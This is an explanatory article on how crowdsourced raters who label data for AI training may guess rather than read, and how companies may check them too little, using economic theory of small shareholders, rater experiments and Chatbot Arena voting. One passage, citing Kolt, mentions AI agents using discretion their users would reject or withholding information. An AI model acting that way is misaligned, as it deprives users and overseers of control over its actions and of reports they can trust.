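# Free-riding and under-monitoring in large pools of crowdsourced human raters

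## Rating pools and the incentives of the people in them

Companies that build AI models rely on large numbers of people, called raters (or annotators or labellers), to show the models what a good output looks like. A rater might mark a comment as abusive, choose the better of two chatbot answers or score an answer. The company combines thousands or millions of these judgements into a dataset, which it uses to train or test a model. The raters who contribute to one dataset form a rating pool.

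Each rater in a pool supplies a small part of the data and usually earns the same whether the model turns out well or badly. Economists and political theorists have long studied situations in which many people contribute to one result and nobody can easily see who tried. The worry is that raters will take less care than the data warrants, and that nobody will have enough reason to check them. How serious this is depends on the pay, the size of the pool, the kind of judgement and who reviews the work.

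### From one click to a trained model

Most rating work consists of labels, scores or preference judgements. A label puts an item in a category, and a score gives it a number. For example, raters on OpenAI's Project Lily score ChatGPT's answers from one to seven, according to IBTimes Australia's *Inside Project Lily*. In a preference judgement, the rater picks the best of two or more answers. The standard method of training chatbots on human opinion starts with these judgements.

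In one such judgement, a rater compares two answers, y₁ and y₂, to a user's question, the prompt x, and clicks on one. The company stores the click with the prompt and the answers, as Z = 1 for the first answer or Z = 0 for the second. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a study of how to check and pay preference raters, treats the click as a draw from a population. A careful rater clicks on the first answer with probability p, the share of people who would prefer it.

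The click then goes through the steps that Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, sets out for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). If several raters judged the same pair, the company first combines their votes, for instance by majority. It then trains a reward model, a separate model that gives any answer a score, r. The usual formula, which the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952, turns two scores into a predicted preference:

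P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = exp(r(y₁)) / [exp(r(y₁)) + exp(r(y₂))]

If answers y₁ and y₂ score 2 and 1, the formula predicts that about 73% of people prefer y₁. Training adjusts the scores so that the predictions fit the clicks. A click on y₁ widens the gap between the scores in proportion to 1 − 0.73 = 0.27, while a click on y₂ narrows it in proportion to 0.73. A wrong click on an easy pair therefore moves the scores more than a right one, and it takes several right clicks on similar pairs to undo it.

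In the last step, the company trains the chatbot with reinforcement learning. The chatbot produces answers, the reward model scores them, and the training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Direct Preference Optimization, a common alternative, skips the reward model and trains the chatbot directly on the rated pairs. By this point, nobody can trace an answer back to a particular rater's click.

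Liu and colleagues also allow for a rater who judges some items with care and flips a coin on the rest. The share she judges with care is her commitment level, η. If 80% of careful readers would prefer the first answer, a rater with η = 0.5 chooses it 65% of the time, which is half of 80% plus half of 50%. Any single click of hers looks the same as a careful rater's.

### Who stands between the rater and the model

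Many raters never deal with the company whose model they train. Staffing platforms such as Mercor, Surge and Outlier recruit them and supply their work to AI companies. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* describes this arrangement from the workers' side.

One rater's experience illustrates how far raters can be from the company buying their work. *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese feature from 凤凰网 on people who lost work to AI and now train it, gives her the pseudonym Katya. A recruiting post by the firm Crossing Hurdles led her to Mercor, where an AI system interviewed her. Mercor put her in a chat channel with several hundred others, who were writing sample questions for a chatbot, ideal answers, and long lists of criteria for judging answers. Each task took hours and then went to other workers for review. Managers referred to the buyer only as "the client", and nobody told Katya whose model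 she was training or what the project was for. The project stopped two days after she started.

At least four parties are involved, and they want different things. The AI company wants a good model and profits if it gets one. The staffing firm wants the AI company to keep buying, which gives it nearly the same incentive as long as the company can tell good data from bad. The reviewer, often a contractor like the rater, checks other people's work and probably has no more stake in the model than the rater does. The rater wants to be paid and to stay on the project.

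The firms do monitor their raters, but often by tracking their time. Mint's *Job seekers find a new source of income* reported that Mercor requires contractors to install time-tracking software. On a project that bianet describes, the client sharply cut the time allowed for each task, raters got no pay for tasks that ran over, and the workforce tripled. Such a limit catches people who idle, but it also denies payment for the task to anyone who needs longer to read properly, so it can push conscientious raters towards guessing.

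Some rating pools have no staffing firm between the raters and whoever wants the ratings. Amazon Mechanical Turk, the setting of several experiments on rater pay, is an online marketplace where people and companies post small tasks at a stated price and registered workers choose the ones they want. Whoever posted the task approves or rejects the finished work.

### How large the pools are

Early rating teams were small. For InstructGPT, the 2022 forerunner of ChatGPT, OpenAI hired roughly 40 contractors. Coyne recounts that when screening candidates, the researchers tended to reject those who agreed with them less than 75% of the time, and that they graded candidates' answers to sensitive prompts. They also took raters' questions about hard cases in a shared chat room, which was practical with so few raters.

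Projects have since grown by a factor of hundreds. OpenAI's projects can include more than 10,000 contractors, according to an internal document cited by the journalist Cox (2026) in *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*. About 30,000 people work through Mercor each week, and Scale AI claims a workforce of more than 700,000, according to beSpacific's *Laid-off lawyers, history PhDs, scientists now part of a miserable gig economy*. Figures for whole firms overstate the size of a pool because they count all workers, not just those who worked on one dataset. If everyone does the same amount of work, each rater supplies 2.5% of the data in a project with 40 raters, but only 0.01% in a project with 10,000.

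Pay varies nearly as much as pool size. Dagens PS's *Så mycket tjänar läkare och jurister på att träna AI*, citing Mercor's own survey of salary data, gives rates of $12 to $25 an hour for simple tasks and $75 to $200 for work by licensed professionals. The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026) reported that Mercor pays its 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day, or somewhat over $130 each on average. A high wage gives raters some incentive even when it does not depend on quality, because a rater who earns $100 an hour has something to lose if the firm drops her. This incentive works only if she thinks somebody might notice bad work.

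### Whose judgement the rater gives

What counts as a bad label depends on the rater's role. Coyne distinguishes three, which he calls extension, evidence and authority.

In the extension role, raters stand in for the company's designers, who don't have time to judge every case. The right answer is whatever the designers would have said. The InstructGPT paper says this openly: "we are aligning to our preferences".

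In the evidence role, raters report on something outside the company. This may be a fact, such as whether a medication dosage is correct, or a community's opinion, such as whether most people would find a joke offensive. Coyne puts Anthropic's 2022 work on a helpful and harmless assistant in this category. The researchers let raters interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit, did not select them for agreement, and banned only a small number whose work was very poor.

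Raters in the authority role represent the public, so their choices count whether or not they are correct, much as a legislature's votes do. A company might want raters in this role for politically contested questions, on which reasonable people continue to disagree.

Coyne is concerned with legitimacy and says little about effort, but the roles matter for effort too. The role that gives raters the most reason to care is also the one in which careless raters are hardest to catch. A rater who applies a company's style rules has no personal reason to care whether the chatbot uses fewer emojis, but the company knows the answers it wants and can easily check her work. It can mix in gold questions, which have known answers and look like all the others. A rater who gives her own view on a political question may care a good deal about how the chatbot ends up answering, but the company has no answer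 key for her opinions. Because it asked for a range of views, it can't tell a random answer from an unusual opinion, and removing raters who disagree with the rest would defeat the purpose.

Companies often leave the rater's role unclear. InstructGPT's raters had instructions to make sure outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", and Coyne points out that a rater could read this as a question about company policy, community standards or her own convictions. Some of the disagreement among raters probably comes from this ambiguity rather than from carelessness.

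### A comparison for 50 cents

Suppose a company pays a rater 50 cents to compare two long answers. She can read both, which takes five minutes, or click on one at random, which takes a few seconds. Reading takes effort that she values at 40 cents, and a careful judgement adds $2 more to the value of the model than a guess does. These numbers are invented to illustrate the definitions. Reading is worth it overall, because it adds $2 of value for 40 cents of effort. But the rater is better off guessing, since she comes out 50 cents ahead if she guesses and only 10 cents ahead if she reads.

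When a rater clicks on a rating without reading the answers, this is moral hazard, meaning low effort by someone whose effort the payer cannot see. The company pays for the click because that is all it sees. If it could see whether the rater had read the answers, it could pay only when she had, and the problem would go away.

Free-riding means contributing too little to a shared result because others bear most of the loss. It requires a group, unlike moral hazard, which can arise between one payer and one worker. In a simple example, raters get no wage but all use the finished model, so the $2 benefit from each careful judgement is spread evenly among them. Reading a comparison carefully takes effort worth 40 cents to the rater. In a pool of four, she gets back 50 cents, so she reads. In a pool of ten, she would get back only 20 cents, so she guesses, and the other nine lose $1.80 between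 them. In a pool of 100,000, she would get back two thousandths of a cent. If each rater has one comparison to do and all of them guess, each ends up $1.60 worse off than if all had read.

Apparent free-riding among paid raters is often moral hazard. A rater on a flat fee gets none of the $2 whatever the size of the pool, so shrinking the pool from 100,000 to ten would not in itself give her a reason to read.

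One possible remedy is to give raters a residual claim, a right to a share of what is left after all fixed payments. In the example, the company's owners hold that claim and the rater gets a fixed 50 cents. If she held 1% of the proceeds, reading would earn her an extra 2 cents, far less than the 40 cents it costs her. She would need a fifth of the proceeds to cover that cost, and at most five people can hold a fifth each. A performance-based payment, a bonus that depends on the measured quality of her own work, does not shrink as the pool grows, but somebody has to measure that quality.

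That leads to under-monitoring, which means checking less than is worthwhile. Raters check the model, and a rater who lets an invented reference through because looking it up takes two minutes is monitoring the model too little if catching it was worth the two minutes. The company can also monitor the raters too little. Suppose 30 of every 100 comparisons are guesses, and re-checking five comparisons, at $1 each, would deter raters enough to cut the guesses to 10. The 20 extra careful judgements are worth $40 and cost the raters $8 in effort. After subtracting $5 for the checks, the net gain is $27, so a company that skips them is under-monitoring. If each check cost $10, skipping them would be sensible, so a low rate of checking doesn't by itself show under-monitoring.

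Low effort is also different from low participation and lack of knowledge, though they look similar in the data. A rater who does three comparisons and leaves may have done all three very well. Another rater may closely read two answers about a drug dosage and still be unable to tell which is right. Her ratings can be as random as a guesser's, and a bonus for quality will not improve them, though training or a different assignment might.

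Any arrangement of this kind raises the questions of who bears the loss from a bad label and who can tell that it is bad. In the 50-cent case, the loss falls on the company and the people who use its model. A staffing firm would share in it only if the client noticed and took its business elsewhere. Only the rater knows for certain whether she read the answers, and she loses nothing by guessing. A reviewer who spent another five minutes reading both answers and disagreed with her label still would not know whether she had rushed or just had different tastes. The company could wait to see how well the finished model performs, but Liu and colleagues describe that as a delayed and noisy measure of any one rater's effort, because it mixes together the work of everyone in the pool.

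## How far raters resemble small shareholders

A company with thousands of small shareholders has much the same problem as a large rating pool. All the shareholders gain if the managers do well, but hardly any of them check what the managers are doing. Economists explained why in six works published between 1965 and 1986, and worked out who might do the checking instead. These works predate AI rating by decades, so they apply to raters only by analogy, and parts of the analogy fail.

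### Why small owners leave the managers alone

The basic argument comes from *The Logic of Collective Action* (Olson, 1965). Olson argued that people who share an interest won't necessarily act on it together, as social scientists had often assumed they would, even if they are all rational and agree on the goal. Whatever one member does for the goal benefits all the others, but she bears the burden of it herself. In a large group she will contribute only if somebody forces her to, or if contributing brings her a separate personal benefit, which Olson called a selective incentive.

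He also gave a test for when one member will provide the common benefit alone. Suppose the benefit is worth V to the whole group and costs C to provide, and the member receives a fraction F of that value. She comes out ahead when F × V is greater than C, or equivalently when F is greater than C/V.

Suppose a rater does 100 of the 50-cent comparisons described earlier. Careful work adds $200 to the value of the dataset and costs her $40 of effort, so C/V is one fifth. If the raters split the proceeds equally, she gains from careful work only when there are fewer than five raters. With five she breaks even, and with 10,000 her share of the $200 is two cents.

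Each member's share of the group's benefit depends on the member's stake and on the group's size. In Olson's example, a property tax cut saves the owner of a vast estate far more than it saves someone with a cottage. The estate owner may find it worthwhile to pay for the lobbying alone, and the cottagers then get their tax cut for nothing. A group with unequal stakes is therefore more likely to get what it wants than a group of the same size with equal stakes. Under Olson's theory, a large pool of raters with equal shares is close to the least favourable case.

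Shareholders in a large company are not much better off. They have the legal power to dismiss the managers, and as a group they have good reason to use it if the managers run the company for their own benefit. But a campaign by a typical shareholder would probably fail, and if it succeeded, nearly all the gain would go to others. Olson noted that most attempts to overthrow a company's management come from people who want to take over the management themselves, which gives them a selective incentive.

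Olson's discussion of large meetings is closer to what raters do. A participant knows that studying the issues probably won't change the decision, and that the decision will affect him the same way whether he studies or not. He therefore prepares less than he would if he were deciding alone. Olson's evidence on group size is weaker than his theory. The sociologist John James found that, in a large bank, subgroups that took action averaged 6.5 members, while those that didn't averaged 14. But the bank's secretary told James that committees should be small "when you expect action", so the task may have determined the size. In experiments by A. Paul Hare, groups of five boys generally did better than groups of twelve, but this could be because twelve boys find it harder to hold a discussion.

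Legal scholars now call the small shareholder's attitude rational apathy. In *Natural-Person Shareholder Voting*, Simkovic (2024) accepts that small shareholders may be less informed and less motivated to vote, and suggests that intermediaries could vote on their behalf.

In *Theory of the Firm* (1976), Jensen and Meckling asked what it costs when the people who run a company don't own it. *just for fun theory of firm 9* (2009) quotes their description of a firm as a bundle of contracts with "divisible residual claims" that holders can generally sell without asking the other parties. Because these claims are easy to divide and sell, a company can end up with many small owners. A manager who owns the whole firm pays the full price of a lavish office, but once he has sold 95% of the shares, he pays only five cents of each dollar.

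Simkovic describes the resulting agency costs as the gap between what shareholders want and what managers do. Jensen and Meckling counted three components: what the owners spend on monitoring, what the managers spend on reassuring the owners, and the loss that remains after both. A rating project has all three. The company pays for gold questions and reviewers, raters may take unpaid qualification tests to show they are competent, and some careless labels still get through.

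### What an equal share does to effort

In the $200 example, a rater either takes care or doesn't, but she can also choose how much care to take. Suppose e hours of careful reading add v·e dollars to the dataset's value and cost her the equivalent of ½ke² dollars in effort, so that each hour is more tiring than the last. One more hour adds v dollars of value and costs her about ke dollars. The efficient number of hours is e = v/k, where the two are equal.

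If N raters share the proceeds equally, a rater gains only v/N from an extra hour of work. She stops when ke = v/N, which gives e = v/(Nk). The other raters' effort doesn't affect her choice, because in this model their work adds to the total without changing the value of hers.

With v = $40 and k = $4, the efficient amount of reading is ten hours per rater, for a net gain of $200 each. Each rater reads for one hour in a pool of ten, and for 3.6 seconds in a pool of 10,000. Total effort is N × v/(Nk) = v/k, so the 10,000 raters put in ten hours between them, as much as a single rater who kept all the proceeds. Recruiting another 10,000 would not increase the total amount of careful reading.

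Small pools do much better than large ones. Two raters who share equally each work five hours, half of what they should, but they still achieve 75% of the possible net gain because the hours they skip are the most tiring. A pool of ten achieves 19%.

The exact figures depend on the cost formula, and the model leaves out pride in the work and the opinion of colleagues. Olson recognised that friends can shame each other into contributing. OpenAI's early team of about 40 contractors, who shared a chat room, may have felt some of this pressure, but strangers in a pool of 10,000 probably feel very little.

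### Why no division of the proceeds is enough

Holmstrom (1982), in *Moral Hazard in Teams*, showed that replacing equal shares with another sharing rule can't eliminate free-riding if the team divides everything it produces among its members and can see only the total. Border (2004) goes through the proof in a set of lecture notes, *Moral hazard in teams*.

Each member of a team chooses an effort level that nobody else can observe. Each member's pay depends only on the team's output, and the payments add up to that output. For a member to choose the efficient effort, her pay must rise by a full dollar whenever output rises by a dollar. This can't hold for two or more members at once, because their combined pay rises by only one dollar.

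That covers only smooth rules, but Border's proof also covers rules that impose a sudden penalty when output falls short. Suppose output is below the efficient level by a small amount ε. Any member could have caused the shortfall, so to deter all of them the rule must cut each member's pay by at least what that member would have saved by slacking. Near the efficient level, each would have saved about ε, so the cuts must add up to about n × ε for a team of n. The rule cannot cut pay by that much, because it must pay out all the output, which has fallen by only ε.

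The solution is to let some of the money go to someone outside the team. Suppose ten raters each add $200 through careful work, making a dataset worth $2,000. The company promises each rater $50 if the dataset reaches $2,000 and nothing if it doesn't. A rater who guesses saves $40 of effort but loses $50, so she reads. The company keeps $1,500 and doesn't need to know who did what. Holmstrom concluded from this kind of scheme that firms whose owners are partly separate from their workers have an advantage over partnerships that share out all their output.

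But the contract is fragile, because a rater who expects even one colleague to guess knows the bonus is lost anyway and might as well guess too. The company makes $1,500 if all ten read but $1,800 if one guesses and it pays nobody, so it would gain by secretly paying a rater to guess. *Moral Hazard in Risk-Averse Teams* (Rasmusen, 1987) found that contracts of this type don't generally achieve efficient effort when team members dislike risk. In a pool of 10,000, one guesser would reduce the value of a $2 million dataset by 0.01%, which is too little for any company to measure.

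Ten years before Holmstrom, Alchian and Demsetz proposed having someone watch the individual workers. Their example in *Production, Information Costs, and Economic Organization* (1972) was two men lifting heavy cargo into a truck. Nobody can tell from the loaded truck how much each man lifted, so somebody has to specialise in watching them. That person might slack too, so Alchian and Demsetz proposed letting the monitor hire and fire workers and keep whatever is left after paying everyone else. He then loses his own money if he stops watching.

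A rating pool is only partly a team in their sense. The company knows who supplied each label, whereas a loaded truck doesn't show how much each worker lifted. If a task has right answers, the company can judge each rater separately and need not tie her pay to the work of 9,999 others. The team problem is more serious for matters of taste, where the clearest sign of quality may be how well the finished model performs.

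### When one owner is large enough to check

*Takeover Bids, the Free-Rider Problem, and the Theory of the Corporation* (Grossman and Hart, 1980) showed that small shareholders can prevent the takeover of a badly run company by free-riding on the buyer. Economists had hoped that such takeovers would deal with bad managers, since an investor could buy the company cheaply, replace its managers and profit from the higher share price.

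Suppose a company has a million shares, worth $10 each under its present managers and $15 under better ones. A buyer offers $12. A shareholder with a few shares reasons that her choice won't decide whether the bid succeeds, and that if it does, the shares she keeps will be worth $15. She refuses to sell. The others reason the same way and the bid fails, although it would have made them all $2 a share richer. If the buyer offers $15, it has no profit left to cover the cost of the bid. Grossman and Hart therefore considered company rules that would deny part of the gain to shareholders who refuse to sell.

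Later work limited the result. *Takeover Bids below the Expected Value of Minority Shares* finds that a bid below the value the shares would reach can succeed when its outcome is uncertain. Holmstrom and Nalebuff (1992), in *To The Raider Goes The Surplus?*, found that the buyer's inability to profit depends on each shareholder having one indivisible share. If holdings are large and unequal, the buyer may keep a significant part of the gain. An activist can instead press for changes as a fellow owner, but *Activism and Takeovers* points out that passive shareholders free-ride on her as well, collecting their part of the improvement after she has paid for it.

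Shleifer and Vishny's *Large Shareholders and Corporate Control* (1986) examines what changes when one investor already owns a large minority stake. In the example, better management adds $5 million to the company's value. An investor who already holds 10% gains $500,000 on her own shares, even if she has to pay everyone else the full $15. She will therefore act if the costs are below $500,000, which is Olson's condition with F at one tenth. Shleifer and Vishny called this a partial solution. She still won't make the improvement if it costs $1 million, even though it would add $5 million to the company's value.

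Today's large shareholders are mostly fund managers. *The Shareholder Democracy Lie* (Gramitto Ricci, Greenwood and Sautter, 2025) reports that BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street together form the largest shareholder in almost every S&P 500 company. Most of the gain from better-run companies goes to the fund managers' clients, so the managers have less reason to monitor closely. Many investors also follow the voting advice of firms such as ISS and Glass Lewis. Gramitto Ricci and colleagues stress that these advisers have enormous influence but no direct stake in the companies they assess. Fund managers and advisers have taken over the checking from small owners, but without the residual claim that Alchian and Demsetz thought a monitor needed.

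### Raters as monitors of the model

One can treat raters as small shareholders and the model as management. When a rater catches an invented reference, everyone who uses the model benefits, but she alone does the work, and as one of thousands of raters she makes little visible difference.

Legal scholars have applied agency theory to AI, usually with the AI system as the agent. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) considers systems that plan and carry out tasks with little human involvement. Such a system may have information its user lacks, use its discretion in ways the user would reject, or pass work on to other systems. Kolt argues that the standard remedies of incentives, monitoring and enforcement might not work on software that makes uninterpretable decisions at great speed and scale. Kolt counts a 2019 paper by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Gillian Hadfield among the most important earlier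 work. That paper compares the objectives designers give an AI system to contracts that can't cover every case. Raters help fill the gaps in those objectives when they judge outputs that no written rule covers.

The shareholder comparison looks worse for raters as AI systems do more on their own, because the systems' output takes longer to check properly. If careful checking still added $200 to be shared but took $100 worth of a rater's effort, a rater in a pool of two equal sharers would only break even, and raters in larger pools would have no reason to be careful.

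Small shareholders neglect to monitor because their share of the gain is too small, but raters on fixed pay have no share at all, which weakens the comparison. Olson made this distinction himself, treating stockholders as the members of a corporation and the people who work for it as employees. In his terms, the wage is a selective incentive that gets people to work for a group they don't belong to. Guessing by paid raters is therefore usually moral hazard rather than free-riding.

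Free-riding should get worse as the pool grows, whereas moral hazard should depend on the chance of getting caught. Companies probably watch raters in large pools less closely, so a researcher who wanted to tell the two apart would have to vary the size of the pool while keeping the checks on each rater the same.

Apathy also harms shareholder votes and rater datasets differently. An apathetic shareholder usually doesn't vote, which leaves the decision to those who do. *Voting on Public Goods* (Döttling, Levit and colleagues, 2024) shows in a model of corporate voting that low turnout can make companies' choices less representative of what citizens want. Giving a fund's investors a direct vote can make this worse, because it breaks up a block that gave small investors some collective influence. An apathetic rater still submits answers, because she is paid for them. Her guesses pull the measured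 preference towards an even split, whereas her absence would only make the dataset smaller.

Unlike shareholders, who can remove a board if enough of them agree, raters can only give information to a company that is free to ignore it. However, every rating used in training slightly changes the reward model's scores, while a shareholder's vote has little effect unless it decides the result.

The comparison with small shareholders works better for users who rate a model's answers without pay. They receive a tiny share of the benefit and can leave the rating to others. The comparison may also fit some paid raters who represent the public on a contested question. A rater who cares a great deal about how a chatbot treats her religion has a larger stake than the average user, much like the estate owner in Olson's tax example.

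### Raters as workers whom the company must check

For most paid raters, it makes more sense to treat the company as the owner and the raters as its agents. Unlike a small shareholder, the company keeps everything the model earns after fixed payments, and it can dismiss a careless rater or have her dismissed. This makes it like the monitor that Alchian and Demsetz described, or like a shareholder with 100% of the shares.

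On flat pay without checks, the rater is better off guessing, as in the 50-cent example. The company could instead check some of the work and pay nothing to anyone it catches guessing. If she earns $50 for her 100 comparisons, reading is worthwhile only if the chance of getting caught is at least 80%, because 80% of $50 is $40, the value she puts on the extra effort of reading. If getting caught also loses her future work worth another $350, she has $400 at stake and a 10% chance is enough, so a well-paid project can manage with few checks.

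An equal share of the proceeds depends instead on the size of the pool. The table compares the three arrangements, assuming a 20% chance of getting caught in the version with checks.

| Arrangement | What careful work brings her | What is left after $40 of effort |
|---|---:|---:|
| $50 flat, no checks | $0 | −$40 |
| $50 flat, 20% chance of losing $400 if she guesses | $80 | $40 |
| Equal share in a pool of 4 | $50 | $10 |
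| Equal share in a pool of 10,000 | $0.02 | −$39.98 |

When raters receive flat pay and their work is checked, each rater faces the same choice regardless of the pool's size. A company with 10,000 raters has to pay for more checks than a company with ten, but it also has more labels to protect. This is a strong argument for checking over profit-sharing in large pools.

A rater's incentive to read the answers depends on checks that can tell reading from guessing. Suppose the company compares each rater's preferences with those of her colleagues and drops the ones who disagree most. If this removes 30% of the guessers but also 25% of the careful raters, reading lowers her risk of being dropped by only five percentage points. If keeping the work is worth $400 to her, reading gains her $20 on average, which is too little to justify the effort, so she guesses. A stricter cut-off, which may also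 drop more careful raters with unusual tastes, would help only if it widened that gap. Holmstrom likewise tied the value of monitoring to how informative it is. Time-tracking software can show that a rater was at her desk, but it reveals little about whether she read the answers.

### Why the company might still check too little

A company that keeps all the gains from checking seems to have a strong incentive to run worthwhile checks. In the earlier re-checking example, the company spends $5 and gains $40 worth of careful judgements, while the raters put in extra effort valued at $8. The company gains $35, which is more than the overall gain of $27. Unless it has to raise the raters' pay to compensate them, its incentive to check is slightly too strong.

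The company might skip the checks partly because it doesn't bear the whole loss from bad labels. If the model's users bear 90% of the $40 loss, the company loses only $4 by skipping the checks and saves $5. As with Olson's group members, it would need to bear at least an eighth of the loss for the checks to be worth their cost. Its share is most likely to fall below that for mistakes that users can't recognise or trace to the model, such as plausible but wrong advice about a medicine. Users who spot a mistake can complain or switch to a competitor, which gives the company a larger share of the loss.

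A company that owns all the proceeds may still check labels too little, because one of its managers decides how much to spend on checking. That manager may be judged on delivering a million labels by March, while any harm from bad labels shows up months later in a model that another team trained. The manager then has as weak an incentive to protect the company's interests as Jensen and Meckling's manager with 5% of the shares, or a weaker one. We can only guess how often this happens inside AI companies.

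Staffing firms' reviewers are often contractors too. Much like the voting advisers whom Gramitto Ricci and colleagues criticise, a contract reviewer influences the result but has no stake in it. The company could give her a bonus for finding errors that later checks confirm, but someone would have to do those checks.

Free-riding in Olson's sense could also arise among AI companies. If a staffing firm supplies the same raters to five clients, a client that pays to find and remove careless raters also improves the pool for its four competitors. Suppose a screening programme costs $30,000 and saves each client $20,000. The five would save $100,000 in total, but none of them would pay for the programme alone. The staffing firm could run it and charge all five, provided they can tell that the labels have improved. Clients can also keep the benefit to themselves, for example by hiring their own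 raters or by testing work only on their own projects. The problem is probably smaller for a company that buys most of a firm's output.

Little checking can also be the right choice. On political questions, more tests that can't distinguish a guess from an unusual view would only waste money and drive away careful raters. Under-monitoring is easier to show on tasks with known answers. A company that asks raters whether dosages are correct is probably checking too little if it has questions a pharmacist has already answered but doesn't mix a few of them into the work.

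## Unpaid raters in a game and on a chatbot leaderboard

Volunteers who rate things for other people resemble Olson's small shareholders more than paid raters do. Their ratings are a public good, which people can use whether or not they helped to provide it. In *The Market for Evaluations* (1999), Avery, Resnick and Zeckhauser therefore expected people to supply too few evaluations. They also saw problems in that people may try products in an inefficient order and that the right number of evaluations depends on what the first few reveal. For example, a sixth restaurant review adds little if the first five diners all fell ill. They proposed a computerised market with prices and subsidies for evaluations.

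A reviewer has even less incentive than a small shareholder. Suppose a restaurant review takes ten cents' worth of effort to write and is worth one cent to each of 1,000 readers. Somebody should write it, because readers gain $10 in total. But the reviewer gets none of that gain, since she has already eaten there and formed her opinion, whereas a shareholder who campaigns for better management gets at least her fraction of the benefit.

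### A bonus for rating ferries

In *Incentivizing free riders improves collective intelligence in social dilemmas* (2023), Tchernichovski, Frey and colleagues built two online games to find out how well a group learns from voluntary ratings. The players were Mechanical Turk workers, who earned $9 an hour plus their winnings but, by default, nothing for rating.

In the lever game, a player sees two levers out of a set of nine and pulls one. Each lever always pays the same number of coins, from one to nine, but players have to discover which pays what. Every five turns, a player decides whether to join a club. Only members see a shared dashboard with the average score that players have given each lever. After each turn, members can add a score from 0 to 100 or decline without penalty.

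The ferry game has the same structure in a more natural setting. Players collect coins on virtual islands and choose between two ferries to reach the next island. The nine types of ferry take from 2 to 20 seconds, and a faster ferry leaves more time to collect coins.

During one half of each game, players received a bonus for every rating they gave, however inaccurate. Some had the bonus in the first half and others in the second. The bonus raised the share of turns that players rated from 35% to 70% in the ferry game and from 37% to 51% in the lever game.

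Tchernichovski and colleagues then compared the players who rated more when they got the bonus with those who didn't. They measured accuracy by R², the share of the variation in a player's scores that the true speeds or payouts explain. In the ferry game, R² averaged 0.44 for players who responded to the bonus and 0.20 for the others. In the lever game, the averages were 0.65 and 0.31.

The bonus affected who rated, but not how accurately. When it ended halfway through the ferry game, the number of ratings from the responsive players fell from 803 to 276, but their accuracy didn't change significantly. The size of the bonus made no difference to accuracy either.

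Flat pay without checks should encourage guessing, as in the 50-cent example, but these players didn't click at random to collect the bonus, probably because they had already done the part that takes effort. A player who has just sat through a 20-second ferry ride knows that it was slow and can give an honest score as quickly as a random one, but a rater comparing two long chatbot answers still has to read them. The experiment is therefore weak evidence of how a bonus per rating would affect preference judgements.

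The term "free rider" in the paper's title can also mislead, because Tchernichovski and colleagues use it for anyone who contributes less to the group, without implying a selfish motive. In the games, it meant a club member who read the dashboard but sometimes declined to rate. These players gave few ratings, but their ratings were better than average. Players who left the club were, if anything, slightly less accurate than those who stayed. These findings don't suggest that a company would gain by recruiting people who guess.

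### Why the reluctant raters were more accurate

The reluctant raters may have been better at estimating. To test this, the researchers had players guess the number of matches in 12 pictures before the game. Performance on this task explained about 7% of the differences in rating accuracy in the lever game and about 1% in the ferry game.

Tchernichovski and colleagues instead favour the explanation that the keenest raters were too generous. Players who gave higher average scores were less accurate, and this accounted for 27% of the differences in accuracy in the ferry game and 19% in the lever game. The players who responded to the bonus gave lower scores than the others, even though they chose slightly better ferries and levers.

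A negative bias can't be the whole explanation, because taking ten points off every score leaves a player's R² unchanged. Harsh scoring helps only if it comes with sharper distinctions. A player who gives almost everything 95, for instance, has no room to mark the best ferry. Some players may also have clicked on a high score out of laziness. The researchers tried to rule this out with a slow slider that made extreme scores take up to three seconds to enter. Average scores fell, but generous players were still less accurate.

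In a separate group, players who scored higher on an altruism questionnaire rated less accurately. Only 68 of them provided valid data, and they filled in the questionnaire after the game, which may have influenced their answers. Tchernichovski and colleagues caution that they can't infer players' motives. A keen player might, for example, rate every ferry to help her remember which were fast.

A simulation separated the benefit of more ratings from the benefit of better ones. It measured how many turns a group would need before someone following the dashboard got halfway from guessing to always choosing the better ferry.

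| Ratings used in the simulation | Without the bonus | With the bonus |
|---|---:|---:|
| Perfectly accurate | 20 turns | 9 turns |
| As accurate as the players' own | more than 500 turns | about 80 turns |

With perfect ratings, the extra participation roughly halved the time. The bonus cut the time by a factor of more than six with the players' real ratings, so much of the gain must have come from more accurate ratings. Even with the bonus, inaccurate ratings delayed the group far more than missing ones did.

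Selecting the raters mattered about as much as motivating them. When the researchers admitted only workers with a 99% approval rate over at least 5,000 tasks, average accuracy in the ferry game was 0.60, compared with 0.34 in the standard group. All these averages exclude players who gave fewer than five ratings, so they don't cover people who almost never rate.

### How votes become a ranking

Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, is a public website that ranks chatbots by visitors' votes. A visitor types a question, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for one of them, for a tie or for "both are bad". According to Arena's *FAQ*, the site reveals the models' names right after the vote and counts only votes cast before the names appear. Anyone can vote as often as they like. By June 2026, Arena had more than 10 million monthly users and had collected over 82 million votes from 700 million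 conversations. That is one vote for every eight or nine conversations, though not every conversation offers a vote.

The site converts votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry formula, which companies also use to train reward models. On Arena's scale, a model with a 100-point lead has a 64% chance of winning a vote, and a model with a 400-point lead has a 91% chance. A tie counts as half a win for each model. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) sets a minimum of 1,000 votes before a model appears in the ranking. Since July 2026, Arena has also shown automatic estimates for models still collecting votes.

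Small differences in score mean little, and Arena made this clearer in November 2025 when it began to show a range beside each model's rank, from the best to the worst position that the statistical uncertainty allows. The site treats two models as tied if their ranges overlap.

### What careless votes do to the order

Suppose 10% of voters click at random. A model that would win 64% of careful votes then wins 62.6%, and its 100-point lead shrinks to about 90. If random clicks are equally common in every pairing, all the leads shrink in much the same way, and the ranking should stay the same given enough votes. With few votes, the random clicks don't cancel out, and models with similar scores can change places.

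Zhao, Rush and Goyal (2024), in *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots*, ran this test on an early set of about 55,000 votes on 64 models. They replaced 10% of the votes with random ones and tracked the ranks of three models. One stayed in 21st place, another rose from 39th to 34th, and the third fell from 36th to 41st. Chance would produce moves in both directions, and the three models together appeared in less than a tenth of the comparisons. The 10% was an assumption, because nobody had measured how many visitors vote carelessly.

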